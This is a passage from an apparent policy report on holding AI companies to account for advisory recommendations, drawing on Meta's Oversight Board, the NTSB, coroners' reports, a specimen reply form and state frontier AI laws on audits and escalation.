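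Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's main assessment. This offers some reassurance but not independent confirmation, and rapid progress may also appeal to the company's investors. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to the company about the redactions. White, its head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Mowshowitz thinks the study was worth accepting the redactions, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

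An independent arbiter might have upheld many of the redactions, since publishing the material could help Anthropic's competitors. But lawmakers are not competitors, and the arbiter could have let them read the evidence in a closed room. If that risked a leak, a second evaluator could have read the same material and published only whether it agreed with METR. The arbiter could also have set an end date for each redaction, after which other researchers could check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. If Anthropic is advancing twice as fast as before, its secrets from the summer of 2026 should also lose their commercial value sooner.

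## Making the company reply

A company can ignore a recommendation even after the body has published it. OpenAI, for example, promised to share the results of its well-being council's work but did not promise to respond to the council's advice. A charter can prevent this with a duty to reply, which requires the company to answer every recommendation publicly, in writing and by a deadline, including those it refuses to follow.

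### Meta's 60-day replies

Turner reported that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from its Oversight Board by the end of 2025. The company originally gave itself 30 days for each reply, according to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021), and now gives itself 60. It answers each recommendation separately. In June 2021, for example, Facebook (2021) counted 19 recommendations in the board's decision on Donald Trump's account. It accepted 15 in full and one in part, refused one, and was still assessing two.

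Meta sorts its replies into five categories. The definitions and examples below come from Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table the company updated on June 5, 2026.

| Category | What Meta means by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing in full | Meta agrees and has done it or will do it | Check whether the data that trains its hate speech filters includes abusive emojis in all languages |
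| Implementing in part | Meta agrees with the overall aim and has done or will do related work | Attach invisible watermarks to everything that people make with Meta's AI tools |
| Assessing feasibility | Meta is studying the idea and will provide updates | Stop moderators from hearing appeals against their own decisions |
| Work Meta already does | Meta's existing work covers it, so no update is necessary | Enforce misinformation rules in a crisis without depending on tips from outside partners |
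| No further action | Meta will not do it, because it disagrees or finds it unfeasible | Write a separate rule for AI-generated content |

Each entry also has a status, which is "complete", "in progress" or "no further updates".

The board grades Meta's replies on whether they address every part of the recommendation, commit to a concrete action and give a timeline. *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the board's staff, reports that 53 percent of Meta's first replies fell short of the top grade because they had no timeline. Many changes involve several teams, which cannot quickly agree on a date. Meta's later updates included dates more often.

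### How a recommendation became a label

In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, edited to repeat the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. Meta left it up because its rule on manipulated media covered only videos that used AI to make people appear to say things they had not said.

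In *Altered Video of President Biden* (February 5, 2024), the Oversight Board agreed that the clip did not break Meta's rule but called the rule incoherent. It recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio, to depictions of people doing things they had not done and to every method of editing. It also asked Meta to define the harms it wanted to prevent. Finally, it recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and instead label every identical copy as significantly altered and potentially misleading. The board would consider this last recommendation complete when Meta had launched the labels and published how often it applied them in the first 90 days.

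Meta replied on April 5, the sixtieth day, and accepted all three recommendations in full. Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* explains that the company wrote its rule in 2020, when realistic AI-generated content was rare. It had since surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82 percent favored warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they never said. Meta said it would start labeling in May and stop removing videos solely under the old rule in July. In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed the reply and promised to monitor the results.

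Meta introduced the labels in May 2024 with the words "Made with AI". They surprised many creators whose images had only minor AI edits, so Meta changed the wording to "AI info", according to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The Oversight Board reports that Meta has since labeled billions of items. The board does not deserve all the credit for the labels, because Meta had begun reviewing the rule in spring 2023, before the board took the case.

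Meta's reply was better than most, but it did not mention two things the board had asked for, the 90-day count and the identical copies. The new label, "Made with AI", also carried a different message, because it does not warn viewers that a video may mislead. The Biden clip contained no AI, so it could qualify only for a more prominent label, which Meta reserves for content with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

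The missing points came up again in later recommendations. In a case about manipulated audio, the Oversight Board asked Meta to put its high-risk label on every copy, and in August 2025 Meta accepted this only in part. The board has also criticized how Meta decides which videos get the "AI info" label. It called Meta's reliance on users to disclose AI content, or on staff to refer it to the policy team, "neither robust nor comprehensive enough". On May 8, 2026, Meta answered seven more recommendations on misinformation and AI-generated content and accepted none in full. That June, its table still listed all three of the 2024 recommendations as "in progress", although Meta had described the first as complete 26 months earlier.

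### Transport accidents and preventable deaths

Two public systems outside AI have required replies for much longer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and has issued more than 13,000 safety recommendations since 1967. It cannot order anyone to follow them, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one in writing within 90 days, saying whether he or she will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free database. For recommendations on airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year and explain any missed deadline.

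The NTSB asks everyone else, such as manufacturers and railroads, to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. According to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it then tells the recipient whether the planned action is good enough, and expects an update at least once a year until it is satisfied. It records its judgment with a public label. The main ones, from the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, are:

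- "Open—Await Response", which every new recommendation receives;
- "Open—Acceptable Response", for a plan that would satisfy the recommendation;
- "Open—Unacceptable Response", for a refusal the NTSB wants the recipient to reconsider, or for action that is too slow;
- "Closed—Acceptable Action", for completed work;
- "Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action", for a different solution that achieves the same goal;
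- "Closed—Reconsidered", for a refusal whose reasons convinced the NTSB;
- "Closed—Unacceptable Action", for a refusal that more correspondence would not change.

Coroners in England and Wales, who investigate unexplained deaths, must write a report when they find a continuing risk to life and believe someone should act on it. The report describes the danger without prescribing a remedy, which coroners may not do. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) tells coroners to address the report to someone senior enough to act. The recipient has 56 days to set out any action taken or planned, with a timetable, or to explain why there will be none. The judiciary normally publishes the report and the reply online.

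| | Meta's Oversight Board | NTSB | Coroners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Meta's own commitment | Law for the Secretary of Transportation; a request to others | Law |
| Deadline | 60 days | 90 days; the NTSB asks for 30 if urgent | 56 days, unless the coroner extends it |
| Who judges the reply | The board | The NTSB | Nobody |
| If nobody answers | The board groups silence with refusals and reframed recommendations | The NTSB can close the case as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received" | The judiciary names the recipient on a list it publishes twice a year |

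Neither public system punishes silence with a fine. A coroner cannot enforce a reply or comment on its quality, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs*, so publicity is the only pressure. There is some evidence that publicity works. The list published at the end of 2024 had 46 unanswered reports, or 15 percent, according to Bevan Brittan's *Non-responses to prevention of future deaths (PFD) reports*. The judiciary removes an entry once a reply arrives, and by mid-2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* showed 25 for that period. Some of the other 21 may have been listed by mistake, since Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025) mentions at least one organization that was on the list despite having replied.

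Some recipients can tolerate the embarrassment. The Ministry of Justice published its own list of organizations that had not answered coroners in 2013, in its *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses*. The ministry now appears in seven of the 25 remaining entries for 2024, and Quora, the question-and-answer website, appears in one.

An AI company's oversight body should use the NTSB's labels and the coroners' list, with two changes. It should warn the company two working days before it reports a missed deadline, to catch mistakes. It should also mark late replies as late instead of deleting their entries, because otherwise a company that always replies six months late would have a clean record.

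### Comply or explain

Under a "comply or explain" rule, a company may decline a recommendation but must publish its reasons. The rule suits an advisory council because the company keeps the final decision. It also suits technical questions on which the company may be right. The NTSB accepts a refusal if the recipient shows that the recommended action would not work or would create other problems. An oversight body should be equally willing to withdraw a recommendation when it hears a good argument.

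A real reason responds to the particular recommendation and depends on facts that someone could check. In January 2021, the board recommended that Facebook soften its enforcement against some COVID-19 misinformation. Facebook (2021) openly refused the following month, saying that it had consulted global health authorities and still believed it should remove false claims that could lead to imminent harm during a pandemic. Critics who disagreed knew what to argue about, and they could ask Facebook to reconsider once the pandemic eased.

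The board got a much worse answer when it asked for a report on how Facebook had enforced all its rules during the pandemic. The company replied that it would "continue to look for ways to communicate the efficacy of our efforts" against COVID-19 misinformation. The reply addressed only one of the rules and did not commit to a report. Shiffman and colleagues attribute this partly to a misunderstanding. The board had combined several requests in one recommendation and had not said what would count as success, and the two sides had communicated only in writing. They later cleared up the misunderstanding in a conversation.

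Suppose a council recommends that a company's chatbot for teenagers send no messages at night. The company could answer, "We care deeply about young people's well-being and continue to invest in industry-leading protections." It could give the same answer to a recommendation about privacy or advertising, which suggests it is an evasion. Or it could answer, "We decline because 4 percent of the teenagers in our trial wrote about self-harm at night, and half of them did so in reply to a message from the chatbot." The council can ask to see those figures and check whether a safer kind of message would work as well.

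Delay or expense can also be a real reason to reject a recommendation. A company that writes "this would delay the launch by five months" tells the public what it is putting ahead of the recommendation. If the full reason contains a secret, the company can give the body the full reason and ask the arbiter described earlier to approve a shorter public version.

### How replies go wrong

A company can accept a recommendation "in part" and leave out its main point. Under Meta's definition, the company only has to agree with the aim and do "work related to the board's guidance", which may not include the action the board recommended. A company could accept quiet hours for teenagers "in part" by adding a setting that is off by default. Such a reply also improves the company's record, because the board counts partial adoption in its figure for adopted recommendations. A company can also do this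 across a whole set of recommendations. Meta agreed to change its cross-check program for prominent users but would not disclose who was in it, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. One remedy is the American rule that requires the Secretary of Transportation, when adopting only part of a recommendation, to explain why the rest was refused.

A company may also claim that it already does what the body recommends. This is sometimes true, but Meta gives no further updates on most recommendations it answers this way. In the Haifa case, for example, the board found that Meta depended on outside partners to report dangerous falsehoods and recommended that it stop. Meta replied that it was already following the recommendation. By December 2023, according to Shiffman and colleagues, Meta had claimed without publishing proof that it had carried out or was already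 following 19 percent of all the board's recommendations. A company that says it already follows a recommendation should have to attach a document that shows the work and is dated before the recommendation. If it has none, the body should record the claim as unproven and keep the recommendation open.

Meta can leave a recommendation at "assessing feasibility" indefinitely. It answered 17 recommendations on June 20, 2025, and its table still listed 12 of them as under assessment almost a year later. Three of those 12 asked Meta to find out how its January 2025 rule changes might harm LGBT people, immigrants and people in the developing world. One older recommendation, on how Meta separates debate about immigration from hate speech, is listed as "assessing feasibility" with "no further updates", so the table doesn't show what Meta decided. Meta even went backwards on one cross-check recommendation,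 changing its answer from "implementing in part" to "assessing feasibility" in its report on the second half of 2024.

Some recommendations do need assessment, since engineers may have to build a prototype before they know whether an idea works. A charter can allow 90 days for this if the company states what it is trying to find out and who is working on it. After the 90 days, the register should list the recommendation as "declined without a reason" until the company gives a proper answer.

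### A specimen reply form

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Responses to a Report to Prevent Future Death* (April 2026) is a template for replies to coroners. The recipient restates the coroner's concerns, describes what it has done or explains why it proposes no action, lists any further action and signs. The form below adds fields to address the failures described above. The example is invented.

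| Field | What the company enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The body's exact words, including its measure of completion | "The chatbot should send no messages between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. to users under 18. Complete when test accounts receive none for 14 nights." |
| Decision | Accept, accept in part, decline, or assess until a stated date | Accept in part |
| Action | What the company will do, and what it will leave out | The chatbot will not start conversations at night. It will still answer users who write to it. |
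| Reason | A specific reason for anything the company declines, with evidence | In our trial, some teenagers wrote about self-harm at night. The council has the figures. |
| Responsible executive | Name, title and signature | The head of the chatbot product |
| Deadline | A date for each version of the product | March 1, for both the phone app and the website |
| Evidence of completion | What the company will publish or give the body | Message logs from 20 test accounts, ten on the app and ten on the website |
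| Next update | A date, even if nothing has changed | February 1 |

This partial acceptance improves on the original recommendation, which would have kept the chatbot silent when a teenager asked for help. The council could record it as an acceptable alternative and change how it measures completion to match.

The executive who signs the reply form should have the power to make the recommended change. If the company declines a recommendation about a serious risk, the chief executive should sign, so that a refusal cannot come from a communications team. The body should publish the signed form beside the recommendation on its own website the day it arrives, with any redactions the arbiter has approved. If only the company publishes the replies, it can later change the categories or move the page.

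Thirty days is a reasonable deadline for replying to ordinary recommendations, since Facebook once set itself the same limit. The company could take another 30 days to add a timetable if several teams have to agree on one. A recommendation about a planned release needs an answer within 7 days, and always before the launch. After a serious incident, the company should reply within 48 hours, even if it can say only whether it will suspend the product.

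### The objection that replies are only paperwork

Critics of such rules can argue that a company forced to reply will produce documents instead of changes. Meta wrote 326 replies in about five years, more than one a week. A candid reply could also become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers will want to write all of them and will commit the company to as little as possible. In the coroners' system, nobody judges the replies, so an empty one removes an organization from the list as effectively as a good one.

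This is a strong argument against an unenforced duty to reply, but a body can reduce the problem by grading replies in public. Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta's weakest kind of reply became less common over time, partly because the board discussed the grades with the company. They worked for the board and had reason to see progress, but they also report that the board began to recommend one action at a time, state how it would measure completion and offer to discuss with Meta what it meant. An oversight body should hold this discussion within a week of each recommendation, before anyone starts drafting the reply.

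Replying takes little work if the body is selective. The example body of 13 can do about 13 urgent reviews a year. If each review leads to two recommendations and each reply takes three working days, replying would take the company 78 working days a year, or about a third of one employee's time.

Lawyers will still read every reply, and a charter cannot stop a court from reading it too. But the charter can state that accepting a recommendation is not an admission of fault, which makes it easier for an executive to agree to a change. An evasive reply also carries a legal risk. If a teenager comes to harm after the company has declined quiet hours, a paragraph about industry-leading protections shows only that the company received the warning. A signed form with a reason and trial data also shows that someone weighed the danger.

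## Checking whether the company acted

The word "adopted" can describe four different situations:

1. The company has accepted the recommendation.
2. The company says it has acted.
3. The company has shown that it acted, with evidence an outsider can check.
4. The change has had the intended effect.

The quiet hours for teenagers in the specimen reply form illustrate these levels. The signed form proves only that the company accepted part of the recommendation. A blog post announcing the quiet hours meets the second level. Logs from test accounts on the app and the website can meet the third by showing that the chatbot no longer starts conversations at night. But teenagers may stay up as late as before, because the chatbot still answers anyone who writes first. Only data on when they chat would show whether they do.

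### The Oversight Board's tracker

Shiffman and colleagues recall that in its first year, Meta's Oversight Board recorded only whether Meta said it would carry out a recommendation. The board could not tell whether Meta had done so, and had not decided what would count as proof. In July 2021 it set up an Implementation Committee of its own members, and then hired staff to collect evidence.

The result is a public Recommendation Tracker. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists seven grades, including one for recommendations Meta has yet to answer. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the totals as of August 18, 2025, and splits refusals into two groups. This report adds the last two columns.

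| Grade | Number | Share | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done, with published proof | 60 | 19% | Shown |
| Partly done, with published proof | 47 | 15% | Shown in part |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% | Accepted |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing work, without published proof | 47 | 15% | Claimed |
| Declined after a feasibility study | 12 | 4% | None |
| Declined | 34 | 11% | None |
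| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% | None |

The tracker's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on Meta. If Meta reports that it has finished but publishes nothing to confirm it, the recommendation stays in the fourth row. "Partly done" is a looser grade, which applies when Meta has carried out a central part of the recommendation, even if it left out another important part.

The demand for proof seems to have had some effect. Among recommendations that Meta had finished with, whether by acting or refusing, the share with unproven claims fell from 29 percent in December 2023 to 21 percent in August 2025. The share with proof of partial action rose from 15 to 21 percent, but the share with proof of full action rose only from 26 to 27 percent.

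### Meta's own count

Meta publishes its own report on the recommendations twice a year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of 326 recommendations. This rate measures promises, some of which are only to study an idea. By August 2025, the board had recorded 12 recommendations that Meta studied and then declined.

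The appendix to the report is more useful because it describes the work on each recommendation. For the second half of 2025, Meta listed 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates. Meta defines "complete" as full or partial implementation "in line with our response", so the label does not mean that Meta did what the board asked. The company checks its work against its own reply, while the board checks it against the original recommendation.

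Meta and its Oversight Board used very different standards to judge whether Meta had carried out a recommendation about research data. Meta had replaced CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on its platforms, with the Meta Content Library. The board recommended that Meta admit qualified former CrowdTangle users to the new tool within three weeks of their applying. It would count this as done when Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75 percent had been admitted on time. Meta marked the recommendation complete after opening a new application portal. It refused to share the list on privacy grounds and pointed to a guide with approximate review times. It gave no actual waiting times, although it could have published those without naming anyone.

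The board also wanted the new tool to be at least as good as the old one. It would consider this achieved if at least 75 percent of surveyed users said they could reasonably continue their research. Meta reported no survey but marked this recommendation complete too, citing its conversations with users and a public list of product updates.

A company may have good reasons to reject the body's measure of success, but it should have to say so in its first reply, when the two sides can still agree on another measure. The public register should show the body's grade beside the company's own.

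### Where the 75 percent comes from

The best-known figure for the board's influence is that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. In its 2024 annual report, the board put the figure at 74 percent of 317, counting recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on, or described as work it already did. The rate for the same groups is slightly higher in the August 2025 table, at 77 percent (243 of 315), perhaps because the board made the two counts on different dates.

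Later versions left out the explanation. In its five-year report, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* repeated this as fact. Yoshino and Lemos were more careful, but their phrase "either whole or in part" does not make clear that the count may include unfinished work and claims without proof.

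In August 2025, the board had published proof of full or partial action on 107 recommendations, or 34 percent. Meta would have had to finish and document about 130 more to reach 75 percent by that standard. The same table can support four different rates:

- 19 percent, counting only recommendations that Meta has shown it fully carried out;
- 34 percent, adding those it has shown it partly carried out;
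- 62 percent, adding work in progress;
- 77 percent, adding claims without published proof.

The board itself has used more than one of these methods. In September 2026, the Oversight Board's home page (2024) still listed 60 percent of its "250+" recommendations as "implemented or in progress". That figure matches the grades Shiffman and colleagues reported for December 2023, if unproven claims are left out.

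A company's adoption rate depends on what counts as adoption. In an invented example, a company receives 100 recommendations, carries out 45 fully and 30 partly, describes 10 as existing practice and declines 15. Its adoption rate is 45 percent counting only full implementation, 75 percent including partial implementation, and 85 percent including existing practice as well. The company would probably quote 85 and a critic 45, and both figures would be accurate. The oversight body should therefore publish the number in each group. If it needs a single headline rate, it should use the share of recommendations that the company has shown it fully carried out.

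### Recommendations that are easy to accept

A high implementation rate may also mean that the body asks for little. Members who want their advice to matter may propose what they expect the company to accept, without deciding to go easy on it.

Suppose a company carries out 90 percent of cheap recommendations and 15 percent of expensive ones. If one oversight body makes 80 cheap recommendations and 20 expensive ones, the company will carry out 72 cheap ones and 3 expensive ones, or 75 percent overall. If another body makes 40 cheap recommendations and 60 expensive ones, the company will carry out 36 and 9, or 45 percent. The second body has a lower overall rate even though the company treated both bodies the same way and made three times as many expensive changes for the second.

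Nobody has measured how far this affects the Oversight Board's figure, but Shiffman and colleagues found that the type of recommendation matters. Changes to Meta's written rules made up 51 percent of the recommendations with proof of full or partial action, but only 28 percent of those in progress. Changes to how Meta enforces its rules made up 29 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second. Rewriting a rule is usually quicker than rebuilding a system, and anyone can confirm the change by reading the new rule, but an adoption rate gives both equal weight.

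A body can reduce the problem by rating how hard each recommendation would be to carry out and how much harm it would prevent. It should do this before the company replies, because members who rate recommendations afterward might decide that whatever the company accepted was difficult. It can then publish a separate rate for the most important recommendations. If the company always accepts its advice, the body should consider whether it has been too cautious.

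### Whether the change worked

Evidence about effects is much rarer. Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact*, updated in October 2025, lists 12 completed assessments, most of them based on Meta's own internal data. That is about one assessment for every 27 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025.

Some of these assessments measure activity more than benefit. One covers the AI labels that followed the altered Biden video. According to the board's annual report, over 29 days in October 2024 users viewed more than 360 million labeled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on 6 million of the Facebook items (about 2 percent) and 13 million of the Instagram items (about 4 percent). These figures show that people saw the labels, but not whether fewer people were fooled. Measuring that would take an experiment comparing viewers who saw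 a label with viewers who did not.

Other figures lack context. The board had asked Meta to stop its automated filters from removing posts about breast cancer symptoms. Meta reported that, over 30 days in 2023, an improved filter sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the earlier version would have removed. Shiffman and colleagues asked how many breast cancer posts Meta removed in total but never found out. If the total was 3,000, the change nearly solved the problem, but if it was 300,000, most users would have noticed no difference.

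A company can also answer a narrow question with a broad number. After Meta wrongly removed a post of Indigenous art, the board asked it to test how accurately its moderators judged art about human rights violations. Thirteen months later, Meta gave an accuracy figure for all its hate speech enforcement and called it "consistently very high". An overall figure can be very high even if the system often makes mistakes about a small community.

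The board has made some measurements itself. It had persuaded Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people Meta considers dangerous. The board's data team found that the daily number of posts containing the word and receiving more than 50,000 views was 19.5 percent higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The rise is consistent with a successful change, but people may also have used the word more because of events in the news.

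A comparison group helps to separate the effect of quiet hours from other causes. The chatbot company could introduce quiet hours in half its countries a month before the others. Suppose the share of teenage users who chat after midnight falls that month from 18 to 11 percent in the countries with quiet hours, and from 18 to 17 percent in the others. Something other than quiet hours probably caused one point of the fall, so the best estimate of their effect is six points. The company and the body should agree on such a plan when the company accepts the recommendation, because nobody can collect figures from before the change once it has happened. If the risk is severe, the company should protect everyone at once and settle for weaker evidence.

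### Who can check

Five kinds of people can check a company's claims, and they need different things from it.

| Who checks | What they need to see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The body's own staff | Internal instructions, product settings, logs, and test accounts the company cannot identify | Whatever the company leaves out of its files |
| An external auditor | The same records in full, the systems that produced them, and the employees who did the work | Problems outside the standard the auditor applies |
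| A regulator | Unredacted records, with the legal power to demand them | Harm that its laws do not cover |
| Whistleblowers | The public register, so they know what the company has claimed, and a safe way to report | What happens outside their own team |
| Outside researchers | Ordinary accounts or a data tool, and freedom to publish | Internal changes that leave no public trace |

The body's staff should do most of the checking because they know what the members meant. To learn whether Meta had acted, Shiffman and colleagues asked for internal process documents and screenshots of the notices users receive. To learn whether the action had worked, they asked for error rates and data on how often users broke the same rule again. They also asked for the test sets behind Meta's automated filters, with the correct answer for each item, the filter's answer and the score at which the filter acts.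 With these, staff can calculate the error rate themselves and see how a stricter or looser setting would change it. The same request would work for a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous answers.

Meta often hesitated to share data, citing privacy and security, and some of the data the board wanted did not exist. In the breast cancer case, Meta could not add up two years of results because of its rules on deleting old data. A charter should require the company to start keeping the agreed evidence, without users' names, on the day it accepts a recommendation.

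Outside researchers can sometimes confirm a claim when the company will not. The board had recommended that Meta allow "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei"), a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader. Meta reported that it had done so but gave no proof. The board's staff searched CrowdTangle and found nearly 30 percent more Instagram posts with the slogan after the decision, though no significant change on Facebook. They could check because the posts were public, but chatbot conversations are private, so researchers who study them need test accounts or volunteers who donate their chats.

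Whistleblowers matter most when the company's records are false or incomplete. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations to regulators or to their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and give their directors a quarterly summary, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

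Whoever checks should do so more than once, because a company can undo a change. In 2023, Meta gave the board data on a feature that warns users before they post something that may break the rules. The feature had issued warnings about more than 100 million posts in 12 weeks, and users deleted their posts more than 20 percent of the time. When the board later recommended a similar warning for hateful posts, it added a request in case the earlier feature was "no longer in effect", so it apparently did not know whether a change it had already verified still existed.

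AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model may behave differently from the one the body checked. Staff should repeat the tests for the most serious risks at every major release and recheck a random sample of the other completed recommendations each year. If 10 of 100 completed recommendations have lapsed, a random sample of 20 has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one that lapsed.

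### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each law requires the company to write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. None of the laws requires a company to report on an advisory council's recommendations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
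|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Duty to report on outside recommendations | None | None | Only to publish the auditor's report, which includes recommendations |

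*California SB 53* (2025), a law archived online by AGORA, requires a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to reveal what they advised or whether it acted on their advice. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

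New York's provisions on these points are almost identical, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The main difference is the regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will carry out the law, and the department has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore ask for more detail about outside advice without a new law, if its powers allow it.

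Illinois comes closest to covering recommendations. From 2028, an independent auditor must report every year on whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for its framework. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. But the audit duties DLA Piper describes do not require the company to reply to the auditor's recommendations, which concern only compliance with the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* starts both the framework duty and the audit duty on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will have little history under the Illinois law to examine.

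All these frameworks leave out most of what an advisory council might discuss. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. This definition clearly excludes chatbots that keep teenagers awake or write erotica for adults.

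These laws can still give a charter some legal force. Suppose a company writes into its framework that it will answer every recommendation on catastrophic risk within 30 days and carry out those it accepts. Since the law requires the company to comply with its framework, breaking that promise could be a violation, and in Illinois the auditor would have to check whether the company kept it. A court might read the law more narrowly. The company could also remove the promise later, but in California and New York it would have to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

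### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, as companies do under the White House Accord. So an audit firm that earns $3 million a year from a developer may lose the contract if it reports that the company broke its own rules. A firm known for finding only minor problems will have no trouble getting work.

Manheim and colleagues warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer without making it safer. They consider external audits better, but only if the standards are credible. An audit can still have value when the audited company pays for it, as listed companies do for their financial audits. But financial auditors work under shared standards that AI auditors do not yet have.

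Illinois requires auditors to be competent and screened for conflicts of interest, and it gives them access to all the material they need. The weak point is that the company decides what to redact before it sends the report to the state, so a regulator might never read the most important passage. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to it.

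The simplest remedy is for the company to pay a fixed amount into the oversight body's fund, and for the body to choose the auditor, set the questions and receive the full report. The auditor would then have no reason to please the company, though it might want to please the body. The charter could limit that by giving the auditor a non-renewable four-year term and requiring it to publish its methods. A new auditor will need several months to learn how the company works, so the old one should stay on for a short handover.

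Another approach is to license auditors. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organizations that audit large frontier developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. A careless auditor could then lose its license and all its clients, which should worry it more than losing one contract. But companies could still pick the most lenient licensed firm. A regulator could assign auditors at random, or have a second firm repeat a tenth of the tests and publish any disagreement.

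Some evaluators refuse payment, as METR did for its assessment of Anthropic. This removes the financial pressure but not the company's control over access and redaction. It also leaves evaluators dependent on donors, who may have interests of their own. Strict rules will reduce the number of eligible auditors, which is already small. If the people drafting a charter have to compromise, they should allow an auditor with past ties to the company before they allow the company to choose the auditor or edit the findings, because readers can take past ties into account.

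### When the company does not act

A company that declines a recommendation and explains why has followed the rules. Escalation is for companies that break their promises by letting a deadline pass without action, making a claim that turns out to be false, or quietly reversing a change. The steps below would suit the specimen body.

| Step | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The day staff find the failure | The company has two working days to correct any mistake in the finding |
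| Register | After the two days | The entry changes to "accepted, not done" |
| Directors | 14 days after the warning | If the problem remains, the chair writes to the company's directors, who must reply in writing within 21 days |
| Public notice | When the directors' deadline passes, or a new date they set | The body publishes the promise, the evidence and any reply from the directors |
| Regulator | At once if lives are at risk or the company may have broken the law | The body sends its evidence to the authority responsible |

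In the quiet hours case, staff might find on March 2 that the website still sends messages at night. The engineers may have forgotten to make the change, in which case a warning would be enough. If nothing has changed by March 16, the letter goes to the directors, who can give orders to the product's managers and may not know that the company has missed its own deadline. Once they have the letter, they cannot later deny having known.

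Public notice harms the company more, so the body should use it sparingly and include the company's side. The charter has to release members from confidentiality so they can give such notice. Axon's ethics board had no such agreed steps between objecting privately and resigning.

Unlike an advisory council, a regulator can demand documents and seek fines, but only if the company may have broken a law. California and New York both let the public report a critical safety incident, though officials have to review only developers' reports. A company can also be referred to a regulator for making a false statement about its own framework. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law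 covers, so the investigation may worry managers more than the fine.

Escalation could lead a cautious manager to refuse a recommendation, because a company that refuses faces one day of criticism, while one that accepts and falls behind may face a letter to its directors and a public notice. The charter can reduce this incentive by letting the company change a deadline once, or withdraw its acceptance, if it publishes a specific reason before the deadline passes. The register should keep the original promise and date beside the new ones, so that a company cannot hide repeated delays.
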